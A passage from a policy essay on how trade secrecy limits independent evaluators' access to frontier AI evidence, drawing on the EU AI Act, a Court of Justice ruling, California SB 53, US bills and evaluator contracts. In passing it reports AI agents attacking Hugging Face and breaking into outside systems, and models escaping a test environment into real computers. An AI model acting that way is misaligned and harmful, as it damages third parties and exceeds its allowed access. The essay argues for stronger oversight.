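In return, Article 78 requires everyone involved to respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the information they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission could therefore read the evidence behind a finding and publish only the finding.

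Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but they can do without external evaluators if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer first judges what access is appropriate. The Commission's own powers matter most when it disagrees with that judgement, because Article 92 gives an evaluator who is refused activations no right to demand them.

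The Act might not have let the Commission examine the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI describes that model as an internal prototype. The Commission could examine a released model that took part, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI would have a strong argument for refusing access to the prototype, which did most of the damage.

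### Who weighs a trade secret in court

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator had refused the contract to an Austrian customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the answer.

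The court decided that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might instead give a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that they would have been approved with €2,000 less debt.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret. The court held that a member state can't settle the question in advance like that.

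The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers people subject to automated decisions, so it gives METR no right to see a model's reasoning traces. But the same procedure could also settle disputes over redactions, because a judge would decide what the company must disclose without making it publish everything. The judge could check whether the lender was using secrecy to hide a mistake, while the lender's formula stayed secret from competitors.

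### California's law and the bills in Congress

SB 53 requires large developers to publish documents describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, where possible, describe what kind of information they removed and why. These descriptions resemble METR's table of missing evidence, but SB 53 doesn't require any outsider to read the original before the company publishes the redacted version. The attorney general might obtain the original in an investigation years later, long after the model has gone out of use.

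The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. But as Goyal and colleagues point out, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under this law, because the roughly 700 agents that attacked the company injured nobody. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only those involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and it counts deception by a model only outside an evaluation designed to bring it out.

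A narrow definition spares the state thousands of reports about minor faults, but it also means the state may not hear of an incident until somebody has been hurt. Congress or California could add a category for agents that break into outside systems. Such break-ins are easy to recognise and should be rare, and a report need not reveal how the agents did it.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Three federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three has become law, and they wouldn't override stronger state laws.

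The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company could not withdraw their access for writing something it disliked, as it can with METR. The evaluators would need skills like METR's, and the government would have to compete with the companies to hire people who have them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so voluntary arrangements would still be needed until then.

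### Secrets that at least one outsider should see

These contracts and laws suggest a common principle that secrecy may limit who sees a finding but should not keep it from everyone independent. Anthropic's estimate of its own speed follows this principle. METR saw the evidence, competitors did not, and the public learned that the result was closer to two than it had sounded. METR had worked this way before, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and addressed the redactions in its public review (METR, 2026).

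The Hugging Face inquiry meets this principle less clearly. The investigators saw many more quotations than they could print, so the redactions did not keep that evidence from every independent reader. More was lost by excluding questions from the inquiry, because the investigators could not look for the answers at all. The principle therefore has to apply to the scope of an investigation as well as to its report. An evaluator could publish a list of the questions the company refused to let it investigate, as Transluce plans to do for requests for access.

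An independent reader must also be able to act on what they learn. If an evaluator discovers that an agent has been stealing a hospital's files, confidentially telling only the developer's board doesn't help the hospital protect itself, for example by changing its passwords. The hospital needs to know which files the agent took and how to keep it out, but it doesn't need the model's reasoning traces or training methods. A contract could allow evaluators to warn the people at risk immediately, even if the full report has to wait.

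Developers reasonably object that every extra reader may leak, as when a US government employee leaked access to xAI's internal models. In 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can also do damage in other ways. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had got into real computer systems from a third-party test environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal their test environments and monitor the models as they run.

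The harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. Stolen weights could let criminals run a dangerous model, whereas a leaked paragraph about training speed might reduce a company's lead. Outside reviewers rarely need the weights to judge that paragraph. A regulator can examine sensitive evidence on the company's premises or inside a secure enclave, and take away notes rather than files. The risk of leaks justifies these precautions, but not withholding the evidence from everyone outside the company.

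Letting the company alone decide what counts as secret is harder to justify. Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model were confidential even if they would not have helped a competitor. Apollo Research obtained a better rule, which bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But unfavourable findings often contain confidential details, so OpenAI can usually cite those instead. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR raw reasoning traces from their most capable internal models, then each decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

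A developer and an evaluator could borrow the procedure from the Austrian case and name a neutral person in advance to settle disputed redactions. The person would need technical advice and a short deadline, because a ruling after two years would come too late, but wouldn't need to see the model. In the Hugging Face inquiry, such a person could have read the seventy or so missing quotations in an afternoon and decided which would have helped a competitor.
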